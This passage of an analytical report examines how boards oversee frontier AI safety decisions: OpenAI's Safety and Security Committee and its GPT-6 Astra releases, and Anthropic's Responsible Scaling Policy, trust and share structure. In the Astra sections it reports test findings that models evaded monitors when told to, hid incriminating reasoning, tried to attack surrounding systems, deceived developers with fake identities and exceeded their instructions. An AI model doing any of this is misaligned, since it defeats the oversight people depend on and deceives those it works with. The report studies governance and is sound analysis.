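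While that investigation was under way, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site summarising the report, added that the team's former head, who had joined from Anthropic in February, would now study AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's head of safety, its ethics lead and its chief futurist had also recently left.

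OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin on 18 August. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then. Both accounts have the work divided by subject among senior staff, but they differ on whether the people doing it still form a team.

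The name matters less to the SSC than who can give it a complete account of a model. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had all the information. OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. If so, the committee can get a full account from one person, but it also depends heavily on how that executive, who works for Altman, presents the evidence. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its denial, so it is not known whether the directors had any say in the change.

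### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It kept some larger training runs on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

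Board safety committees exist for decisions like this one. There was no published standard for a Critical model's safeguards, so the release rested on judgment, and OpenAI's recent record on containment was bad. Its own evidence on the model was also mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers used known tricks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. It also did not try to attack surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while the previous model, without its usual safeguards, had tried in 56% of runs. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers told it to.

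A director could reasonably have voted for release on this evidence, or asked for another month of work on monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors voted or asked for anything. OpenAI's statements of 1 and 3 September explain the delay, the tests and the safeguards but do not mention the SSC or the board. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents a week after the release, according to a TechCrunch article that Syzov (2026) published in Ukrainian. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

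Later that month the UK AI Security Institute published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. In some attacks it used fake identities to deceive software developers. The tests differed from OpenAI's, and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Still, a committee that relied only on OpenAI's pre-launch results would have had a more favourable picture of the model than the institute's.

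### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), it had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding its instructions in pursuit of a task. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, traced the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. He called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company would not release the model at all. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so both descriptions are partly true.

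The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without a government telling it to. None of these accounts attributes the decision to the board or the SSC. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can withhold a model without asking any director.

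The decision came 19 days after Paul Christiano joined the committee, but the timing is weak evidence that he influenced it. Management had been pausing training and slowing releases since July, well before he arrived, and neither he nor OpenAI has said that he pressed for the delay.

Christiano's public warnings have been about AI in general. In a November lecture, he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year, AI systems pursuing the wrong goals would kill or enslave his listeners, or otherwise disrupt their lives. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, found such remarks hard to reconcile with a seat on OpenAI's board. The remarks show that a member of the SSC can speak publicly about the technology in alarming terms while the committee's view of each release stays confidential.

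### Whether no known halt means no influence

| Date | Matter | The committee's publicly known part |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 | Reviewed launch criteria and test results |
| Not disclosed | Unnamed releases | Sometimes asked for more data before a final review |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Oversaw the investigation and received regular briefings |
| August 2026 | Training pauses and slowing of Astra | None known |
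| September 2026 | Release of GPT-6 Astra | None known |
| September 2026 | Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | None known |

A committee could have a good deal of influence and still leave this record. Suppose the safety committee at Larkfield, the invented company, reads the first worrying biology results in April and tells the chief executive that it won't accept the filters as they are. Engineers repair them in May, and the model is released on 1 June as planned. If the committee had read nothing and the engineers had noticed and repaired the weakness themselves, customers would have seen the same model on the same day. No release is halted in either case, though in the first the committee's objection led to the repair.

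The lack of publicly known objections is weak evidence of whether the committee is diligent or passive. If a diligent committee would object to one major release in ten, and half of its objections would become public, there would still be a 60% chance that outsiders heard of none over ten releases. With a passive committee, they would never hear of any. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of committee equally likely should, after ten releases without a known objection, put the chance of a passive one at about 63%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would leave considerable doubt.

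OpenAI's choice of when to mention the committee may be slightly more informative. The company named it when describing the o1 review and again within days of disclosing the Hugging Face incident, both times to reassure the public. A strong committee review of Astra would have been at least as reassuring, so the committee's absence from both September statements is some reason to suspect it played a smaller role. But OpenAI may just as well have wanted to avoid leading people to expect the committee's verdict on every model.

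Better evidence would have to show what changed between management's proposal and the launch. The most useful documents would be the Safeguards Report as the committee first received it, the committee's dated questions, and the version of the report in force on release day. If the committee asked in writing for a stronger filter and the filter then appeared, that would be strong evidence of influence. If the papers regularly reached members after Altman had decided, or if members never asked for anything, that would be strong evidence against quiet influence. OpenAI could protect its technical secrets by instead publishing yearly figures on how many releases the committee reviewed, how many days' notice it had, and how often it asked for more tests, stronger safeguards or a later date.

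Even those totals would mix the committee's influence with management's own caution, because executives often agree to changes they were already going to make. The committee's influence is clearest in cases where management wanted to go ahead and directors did not. GPT-6.1 Astra would be a good case to examine first. Minutes or sworn testimony could show whether Altman had already decided to withhold the model when the committee first heard about its test results, or was still planning an October launch.

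Christiano's standard, that outsiders should judge developers by what they can verify, is sensible for OpenAI as a company. But outsiders cannot apply it to his own committee while its dealings with management are secret, because a model might behave well for reasons unrelated to the directors' review.

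## What Anthropic's policy sends to its board and trust

Anthropic's safety framework requires the directors' agreement before the company can go ahead with a risk that it justifies largely by pointing to the risks other companies' models pose anyway. OpenAI's framework has no such rule. Otherwise, Anthropic's chief executive and one designated employee decide, and the directors learn of the decision afterwards.

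Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic reports to both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT's trustees elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as having no financial stake and having expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. On some matters, the trust has stronger rights than the board.

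### The ordinary Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the catastrophic risks of its models and whether the benefits justify those risks. The report covers every publicly released model. It also covers models that only employees use, if those models could pose much greater risks than earlier reports described, either by pursuing goals nobody intended or by automating AI research. For each threat, Anthropic describes its test results, its safeguards and the remaining risk.

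Specialists inside the company draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. After approving the report, they "promptly" send it to the board and the trust, with their decision and the internal comments.

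The board and the trust therefore have a right to be notified after the decision is made. The papers they receive give them more detail than the "visibility into processes" that OpenAI's framework promises its Safety and Security Committee. A director who reads the internal comments can see that a specialist disagreed, without having to suspect it and ask.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, had this policy, and its chief executive and RSO approved a Risk Report on 28 May. The directors might receive the papers the next day or, if "promptly" meant a week, after the 1 June launch. They could still meet and order a delay, but the trustees could only object, or replace directors later.

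The wait could be longer than in that example, because Anthropic does not tie its Risk Reports to releases. If Larkfield had published a report in April, the next might not appear until October, four months after the launch. The company would have to publish a separate risk analysis when it released a model that it judged significantly more capable than any it had analysed before, but no clause requires anyone to send that analysis to the board or the trust. For a riskier model that only employees use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, and staff may have been using the model throughout.

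The ordinary procedure requires agreement only from the chief executive and the RSO. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree, for example if the RSO refuses to approve a report, and the board has no stated role in choosing or removing the RSO.

### When the board and trust must both approve

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must each explicitly approve the Risk Report.

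In an invented example, Larkfield's biologists estimate that rival models already on sale create a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack by amateurs in the next year. Larkfield's model would create a 0.9% chance if it were the only one of its kind, but adding it to the market raises the total only from 1% to 1.1%. A company would probably hold the model back if it looked at the absolute risk of 0.9%, but might decide that the model's benefits were worth the marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points.

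But every company can reason this way. If Larkfield and a rival are both deciding whether to launch, each can treat the other's model as a given and conclude that its own adds little. Both then launch, although the world would have been much safer if both had waited. The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition should exclude some of these cases. It fits a model whose weights anyone can already download, but not a competitor's launch planned for mid-June, which the competitor could still cancel. Directors asked to approve such a report would need to find out which kind of rival model management meant.

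Anthropic allows the argument because, it says, catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning holds only if the others would continue and Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer. Management has a commercial interest in believing both, so it makes sense to require someone else's consent here.

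The independence that the board's consent adds depends on who votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), the board had six directors and one empty seat in early October 2026. Two of the six were Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The RSP does not require Amodei to abstain, so he would have needed only two other votes, possibly including his sister's, to win the board's approval for a report he had already approved himself. The tie-break may not have survived Anthropic's stock market listing in November, because loops expected the company to amend its charter again before then.

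The trustees' consent is harder for management to obtain, since no executive sits among them. Outsiders do not know how many trustees would have to consent, because the agreement governing the trust is not public. The trust's right is also weakly protected, because it exists only in the RSP, a voluntary policy that the board can amend after consulting the trustees. If they refused consent, the board could amend the policy to remove the requirement, and the trustees would have to rely on their power to replace directors. OpenAI's committee is somewhat better protected, because OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's powers.

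The policy also leaves open who decides whether marginal risk has played a major role. In practice the chief executive and the RSO decide, because they receive the report first and interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's listed duties. They therefore judge for themselves whether they need permission or can decide alone.

They could reach a convenient answer in good faith. Suppose Larkfield argues in its report that the filters make the risk acceptable, and later adds that rivals sell similar models anyway. The chief executive may sincerely regard the filters as decisive, while her biologists may think that nobody would have accepted four successful attacks in fifty without the point about rivals. A stricter rule would require approval whenever the decision would have changed without the marginal argument, and would let the board or the trust invoke the rule. Currently, the board, the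 trust and the employees who see the report can complain once it reaches them, but the model may be in use by then.

Published Risk Reports give outsiders a partial check. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and rests its case even partly on marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from February 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted one from August. If either report contains these passages, readers can tell that marginal risk played some part. But Anthropic does not have to publish its judgment of whether that part was major, which would have required the board and trust to approve,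 and it does not have to record how they voted.

### Outside reviews, reported breaches and policy changes

The remaining clauses divide their rights unevenly between the two bodies.

| Matter | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Notification after the decision | Notification after the decision |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Approval | Approval |
| Changes to the RSP | Approval | Consultation |
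| Having a Risk Report reviewed by outsiders | No stated right | Can require it |
| Choice of reviewers | Consultation | Approval |
| Plans for training, tests and safeguards | No stated right | Regular briefings |
| Staff reports of breaches | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious cases | No stated right |
| Finding that a report is significantly redacted | Own judgment is enough | Own judgment is enough |

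The trust gained its rights over outside reviews in version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, according to Anthropic's public log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The same version made regular briefings for the trustees a formal requirement. The briefings cover model training, tests, safeguards and risk analysis, so the trustees may hear about a model well before it appears in a Risk Report. However, the policy does not define "regularly", and management gives the briefings.

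An outside review is more valuable to the trustees because management does not write it. The reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can give misleading results, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information.

The outside review can reach the board and trust weeks after the report does. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the two bodies, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. If Larkfield's trustees received a report on 1 June, the review might not arrive until 8 July. Anthropic has written that it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. In a marginal risk case, the trustees could already insist on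 it by requesting a review and withholding their approval until they had read it, but ordinary cases don't require their approval.

Anthropic must arrange a review, even if nobody asks for one, when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the trustees could do so without management's agreement.

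They would also need Anthropic to have concluded that the model was highly capable. That test is demanding, because either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Version 3.4 made clear that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The trust's power to request a review is more useful because it applies to any Risk Report.

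Information about suspected breaches goes to the board instead. Staff can report them anonymously, and the directors receive a quarterly update on these reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. Management must promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any complaint about the RSO, so an employee who believed that the RSO had wrongly played down the role of marginal risk could reach a director without going through management.

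The policy also requires Anthropic to give at least 200 employees each Risk Report without redactions, so many employees know enough to complain. Until July 2026, Anthropic had promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular security clearance, who now get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### What the board gained and lost between versions

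The first RSP, published in September 2023, involved directors earlier. It relied on tests specified in advance, which the board had to approve. Version 2.0 dropped this approach in October 2024. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance, and that predefined tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold.

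Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy supports the practical complaint. The company had replaced the specified tests of autonomous behaviour with others it considered better, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. Directors who meet a few times a year cannot easily keep up with researchers who revise their tests every few weeks. But when tests needed approval in advance, management could not switch to an easier one after seeing a worrying result. The board still approves the thresholds, because they are part of the policy, but it no longer has a say in how Anthropic measures whether a model has reached one.

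Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk at an acceptable level. The chief executive and RSO made the decisions under that version too, but they had to tell the board and trust about any decision to release a model before going ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February, withdrew the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the latter recommendations on its own. The rewrite also introduced the periodic Risk Reports and the practice of notifying directors after a report's approval.

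In exchange, the board and trust gained their approval right in marginal risk cases. The board gained less than the trust because it already had a vote. Under version 2.2, a chief executive who wanted to release a model without the required safeguards would have had to ask the directors to change the policy. The trustees had only a right to be consulted about such a change.

The loss of a fixed standard affects both the board and the trust. Directors could once ask whether the listed safeguards were in place, and a layperson could understand the answer. They must now judge whether benefits outweigh risks and how competitors are likely to behave, mostly on evidence that management has selected.

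Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. It will hold back development and release as needed if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. The board has no stated role in deciding whether the evidence is clear enough to trigger either commitment.

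The directors did have a formal role in the rewrite. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the first two versions, quotes the clause under which the board approves policy changes in consultation with the trust. Version 3.0 therefore needed the board's approval, and it was probably the most important safety decision the directors have faced under the policy. Anthropic's log contains no account of the vote or the trustees' advice. Anthropic issued four more versions by July. Most of the changes were small, and a board that approves a new text almost every month may come to treat its approval as routine.

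The research organisation GovAI gave the new policy cautious support in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concluding that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. GovAI valued the added transparency of the Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

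GovAI's argument about honesty is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure. But a promise that is hard to withdraw also has value, because management has to go to the board, explain itself and take public criticism if it wants to drop it. Anthropic went through this once, in February 2026. In future, management will have to explain less when it decides to go ahead despite high risk, unless the directors and trustees demand more. Self-reporting is also a problem for the directors and trustees, because the chief executive has already approved the report they receive.

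### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, first disclosed in the October 2026 share filing. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, names two members: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump. The trust elected both, and neither works for Anthropic, so the committee is more independent of management than the full board.

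Narasimhan runs a large company that must test dangerous products before selling them. That experience is useful for judging biological risk, but the job also limits his time for oversight. The committee has no AI researcher comparable to Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, who sit on OpenAI's committee, so it would depend more on staff or outside reviewers to interpret technical evidence.

The committee's powers are much less clear than its membership. Version 3.4 of the RSP does not mention the committee and assigns every right in the policy to "the Board". Law professor Kevin Frazier, discussing the prospectus with Stokel-Walker, did not recall any explicit requirement that management defer to the board over whether to release a dangerous model. The committee might study Risk Reports in detail and advise the other directors, or the board might have authorized it to act alone.

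The difference would matter most in a marginal risk case. If the board has delegated its approval to the committee, management must convince two outside directors, and the Amodei siblings have no vote on a report that one of them has already approved. If the committee only advises, both siblings vote with the rest of the board.

### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular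 incident or concern had prompted the decision.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers of the share filing had expected less. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay. The paragraph begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the trust. This is only weak evidence that they had no part in the decision, because chief executives often write "we" for decisions that a board has debated. Directors would also ordinarily discuss a delay to the company's main product, especially around a stock market listing that raised $81 billion.

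No rule required a vote, though. Version 3.1 of the RSP had stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and the policy requires the board's and trust's consent only for some decisions to proceed. As with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, management itself chose to hold back, so the episode does not show what would happen if directors wanted a delay and the chief executive did not.

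The decision to resume is a better test. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, but the announcement does not specify that standard or who will judge whether Anthropic has met it. Under the RSP, the RSO approves development decisions. Unless Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, training could restart in January without a vote by the board or the trust.

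## Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Two small groups have controlled the elections to Anthropic's board since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker reported that day that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors and the company's seven co-founders control the vote on the other three. The investors who bought shares that day cannot outvote either group. The trust elects a majority of the board, but this is a slow and indirect way to affect a model release.

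### How the trust works

When it announced the trust in 2023, Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance leaves out many of the people AI could harm. The general public bears risks from AI but, unlike customers, employees and suppliers, has no contract through which to demand anything in return. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors could weigh the public's interests, but nobody could dismiss them for neglecting those interests. Anthropic created the trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder", to hold them accountable for those interests.

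The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Unlike most trusts, which hold property for particular people, it holds property for an aim. That aim, which is also Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly strikes the balance that the law requires of a PBC.

The trust's property is a single share of Class T stock, which has no financial value and no vote on general stockholder business. The share carries the right to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, according to Anthropic's S-1 filing. Because the trust is entitled to a majority (five directors on a board of nine, for example) and not to a fixed number of seats, management could not dilute its power by enlarging the board.

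Anthropic must also give the trust advance notice of some drastic steps. According to loops, two examples in the charter are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trust has only a right to be notified, so trustees who wanted to prevent such a step would have to work through the directors they elect.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, hold no Anthropic stock, and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from that group, and he chairs the trust. Paul Christiano, another of the first five, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

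| Trustee in late October 2026 | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of a global health organisation |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist |
| Vacant since August | |

Bernanke joined in July, when Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Stubbs joined in October. Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety research. They may therefore find it hard to judge a technical argument in a Risk Report, or to tell which board candidates could judge one. The trust's right to have outsiders review those reports partly makes up for this.

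Management has some influence over who becomes a trustee. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The trustees can reject the company's advice, but the company picked the original group and has been able to comment on later choices. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five people this much responsibility is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

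The vacancy gives some support to those doubts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no public evidence that he favoured management as a trustee. But a ban on owning stock does little to protect trustees' independence if the company can offer them a senior job. Requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before working for Anthropic would help.

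Cuéllar's departure left three trustees until Stubbs arrived on 21 October, five days before Anthropic published its plans for the listing. If the trust decides by simple majority, two of them could have chosen most of the board of a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion, instead of the three needed when all five seats are filled.

### From one board seat to four

The trust's power grew in stages. Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its first investment documents in 2021, but the committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. In the meantime, the company redesigned the committee as a trust. The trust would start with one of five board seats and gain more as Anthropic reached milestones based on time and funding, with a majority guaranteed within four years. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works better with simple governance, and that a gradual start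 would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure.

The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed, then Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who now form the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 meant the trust had chosen four of the seven directors, a year ahead of the deadline. It lost that majority about a month later, when Kreps resigned in May. In the post, loops supposes that he had a conflict of interest.

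By early October the trust had not replaced him. Of the other three directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei held seats that the common stockholders elected, and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist, held one that belonged to preferred stockholders. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had elected only half of the directors in office.

### What the empty seat changes

Most board decisions need a majority of the votes. On a board of six, the trust's three directors could tie with the other three but not outvote them. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

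If the trust's directors all vote against management and the other three all support it, the result depends on which side needs the board to act.

| Proposal | Six directors, with the tie-break | Six directors, without it | Seven directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a delay that management opposes | 3–3, and the chief executive defeats it | 3–3, so it fails | Passes 4–3 |
| Approve a Risk Report that management wants approved | 3–3, and the chief executive carries it | 3–3, so it fails | Fails 3–4 |

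A tied vote to order a delay fails with or without the tie-break, because it lacks a majority. The tie-break matters when management needs the board's consent, because it turns a tie from a refusal into an approval. Management needs that consent for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, although the trustees would also have to approve the report separately.

Dario Amodei could not have used the tie-break to save his own job, because he would have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his dismissal. But a 3–3 vote would not have removed him either. The trust's directors could have dismissed him only if Razavi or Daniela Amodei had joined them, or if he had stayed out of the vote, which they would then have won 3–2.

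A fourth trust director would turn each of these ties into a majority of one, but the trust's side would lose if even one of its four directors agreed with management. If each had an independent 90% chance of supporting a particular delay, all four would support it about 66% of the time. The four are also free to disagree with the trustees who elected them. Like other directors, they owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and the ban on owning Anthropic stock covers the trustees but not the directors.

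Anthropic is not known to have announced a successor to Kreps. It is also unclear whether the tie-break survived the charter changes that came with the listing. Neither the cover pages of the S-1 nor KSL's Reuters article on the board's new rules mentions it. The empty seat gives management an advantage only until the trustees fill it, which they can do themselves.

### Shares and votes after the listing

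The listing changed who elects the other three directors. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other stockholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
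| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors who are not the trust's. This gives them a majority even if every other stockholder opposes them, and selling more Class A shares would not reduce their percentage. Their ordinary shares alone would have left them far short of a majority. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to a person close to it cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing stockholders to approve the arrangement before the listing.

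The founders have to cast the Class F vote as a group. If a majority of those still in the holding company cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Four of the seven founders can therefore direct the vote, but if no four agree, the decision generally passes to the public stockholders.

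Outside investors lost some representation in this change. In 2023 Anthropic had created a board seat for investors to ensure that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future". Now the founders can elect all three directors whom the trust does not elect. If the founders agree with each other, this strengthens management's side of the board, because an investor's representative might have disagreed with Dario Amodei for independent reasons. But that representative could just as easily have pushed for a faster release.

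Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't have to follow some of the usual requirements for independent directors. KSL attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. Oddly, a trust that Anthropic designed to be independent of management helps exempt the company from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, which in most companies proposes board candidates. She also chairs the board and belongs to the founders' holding company. The trustees can ignore any candidate the committee suggests, but they have no announced staff of their own and may rely on the company for names.

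The founders' control ends once there have been fewer than three of them in the holding company for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave first, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which they can do without losing the vote. Unlike the founders' control, the trust's power has no end date.

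Once the founders' share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. Public stockholders would then be able to elect the three directors who do not come from the trust. If those three seats fell into different groups, filling them all would take three annual meetings, and the trust would still have the other four seats. Companies once used staggered boards like this to make hostile takeovers harder, but most large US companies have since given them up. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as misconduct. The trust could then remove a director because it distrusts their judgment only if the charter makes an exception.

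### Replacing directors to stop a release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. This is true of the few Risk Reports that need the trustees' approval under Anthropic's safety framework, but not of releases in general. As Popular AI points out, Anthropic states in its S-1 that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. In 2023 the company wrote that it expected the trust to deal with extreme events and long-range issues, for instance by making sure executives had reason to test models carefully instead of trying to be first to market.

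The trustees' general remedy is to change the board. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, has a full board on Anthropic's model. On 20 May its directors vote 5–2 to proceed with the 1 June launch, with two of the trust's four directors siding with management. The trustees think the filters are too weak, so they remove those two directors the next day. Opponents of the launch would still lose 2–3 on the remaining board of five. One replacement who shares the trustees' view would make the vote 3–3, and the delay would fail. Two such replacements would give a 4–3 majority for delay.

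Both new directors would have to accept the job, study the test results and oppose the chief executive at their first meeting, all before 1 June. They could not properly promise their votes in advance, because directors must exercise their own judgment. The trustees of Anthropic's trust spent at least four months looking for a successor to Kreps without appointing one. They may have been waiting for the right person, or for the listing to settle the board's structure, but the delay makes it hard to believe they could replace two directors in less than two weeks.

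The trust's power is better suited to a dispute that lasts for months, in which the trustees could gradually change the board. The prospect of losing their seats might also make directors object earlier, but there is no public evidence of how strongly it affects Anthropic's directors. The trust is not known to have removed a director or elected one whom management opposed.

A board chosen by the trust would also face pressures besides votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. If the directors ordered a long delay and Anthropic missed a target as a result, it could lose some of this money, and with it the computing power for its next models. Employees could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did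 in 2023.

### Whether stockholders can undo the trust

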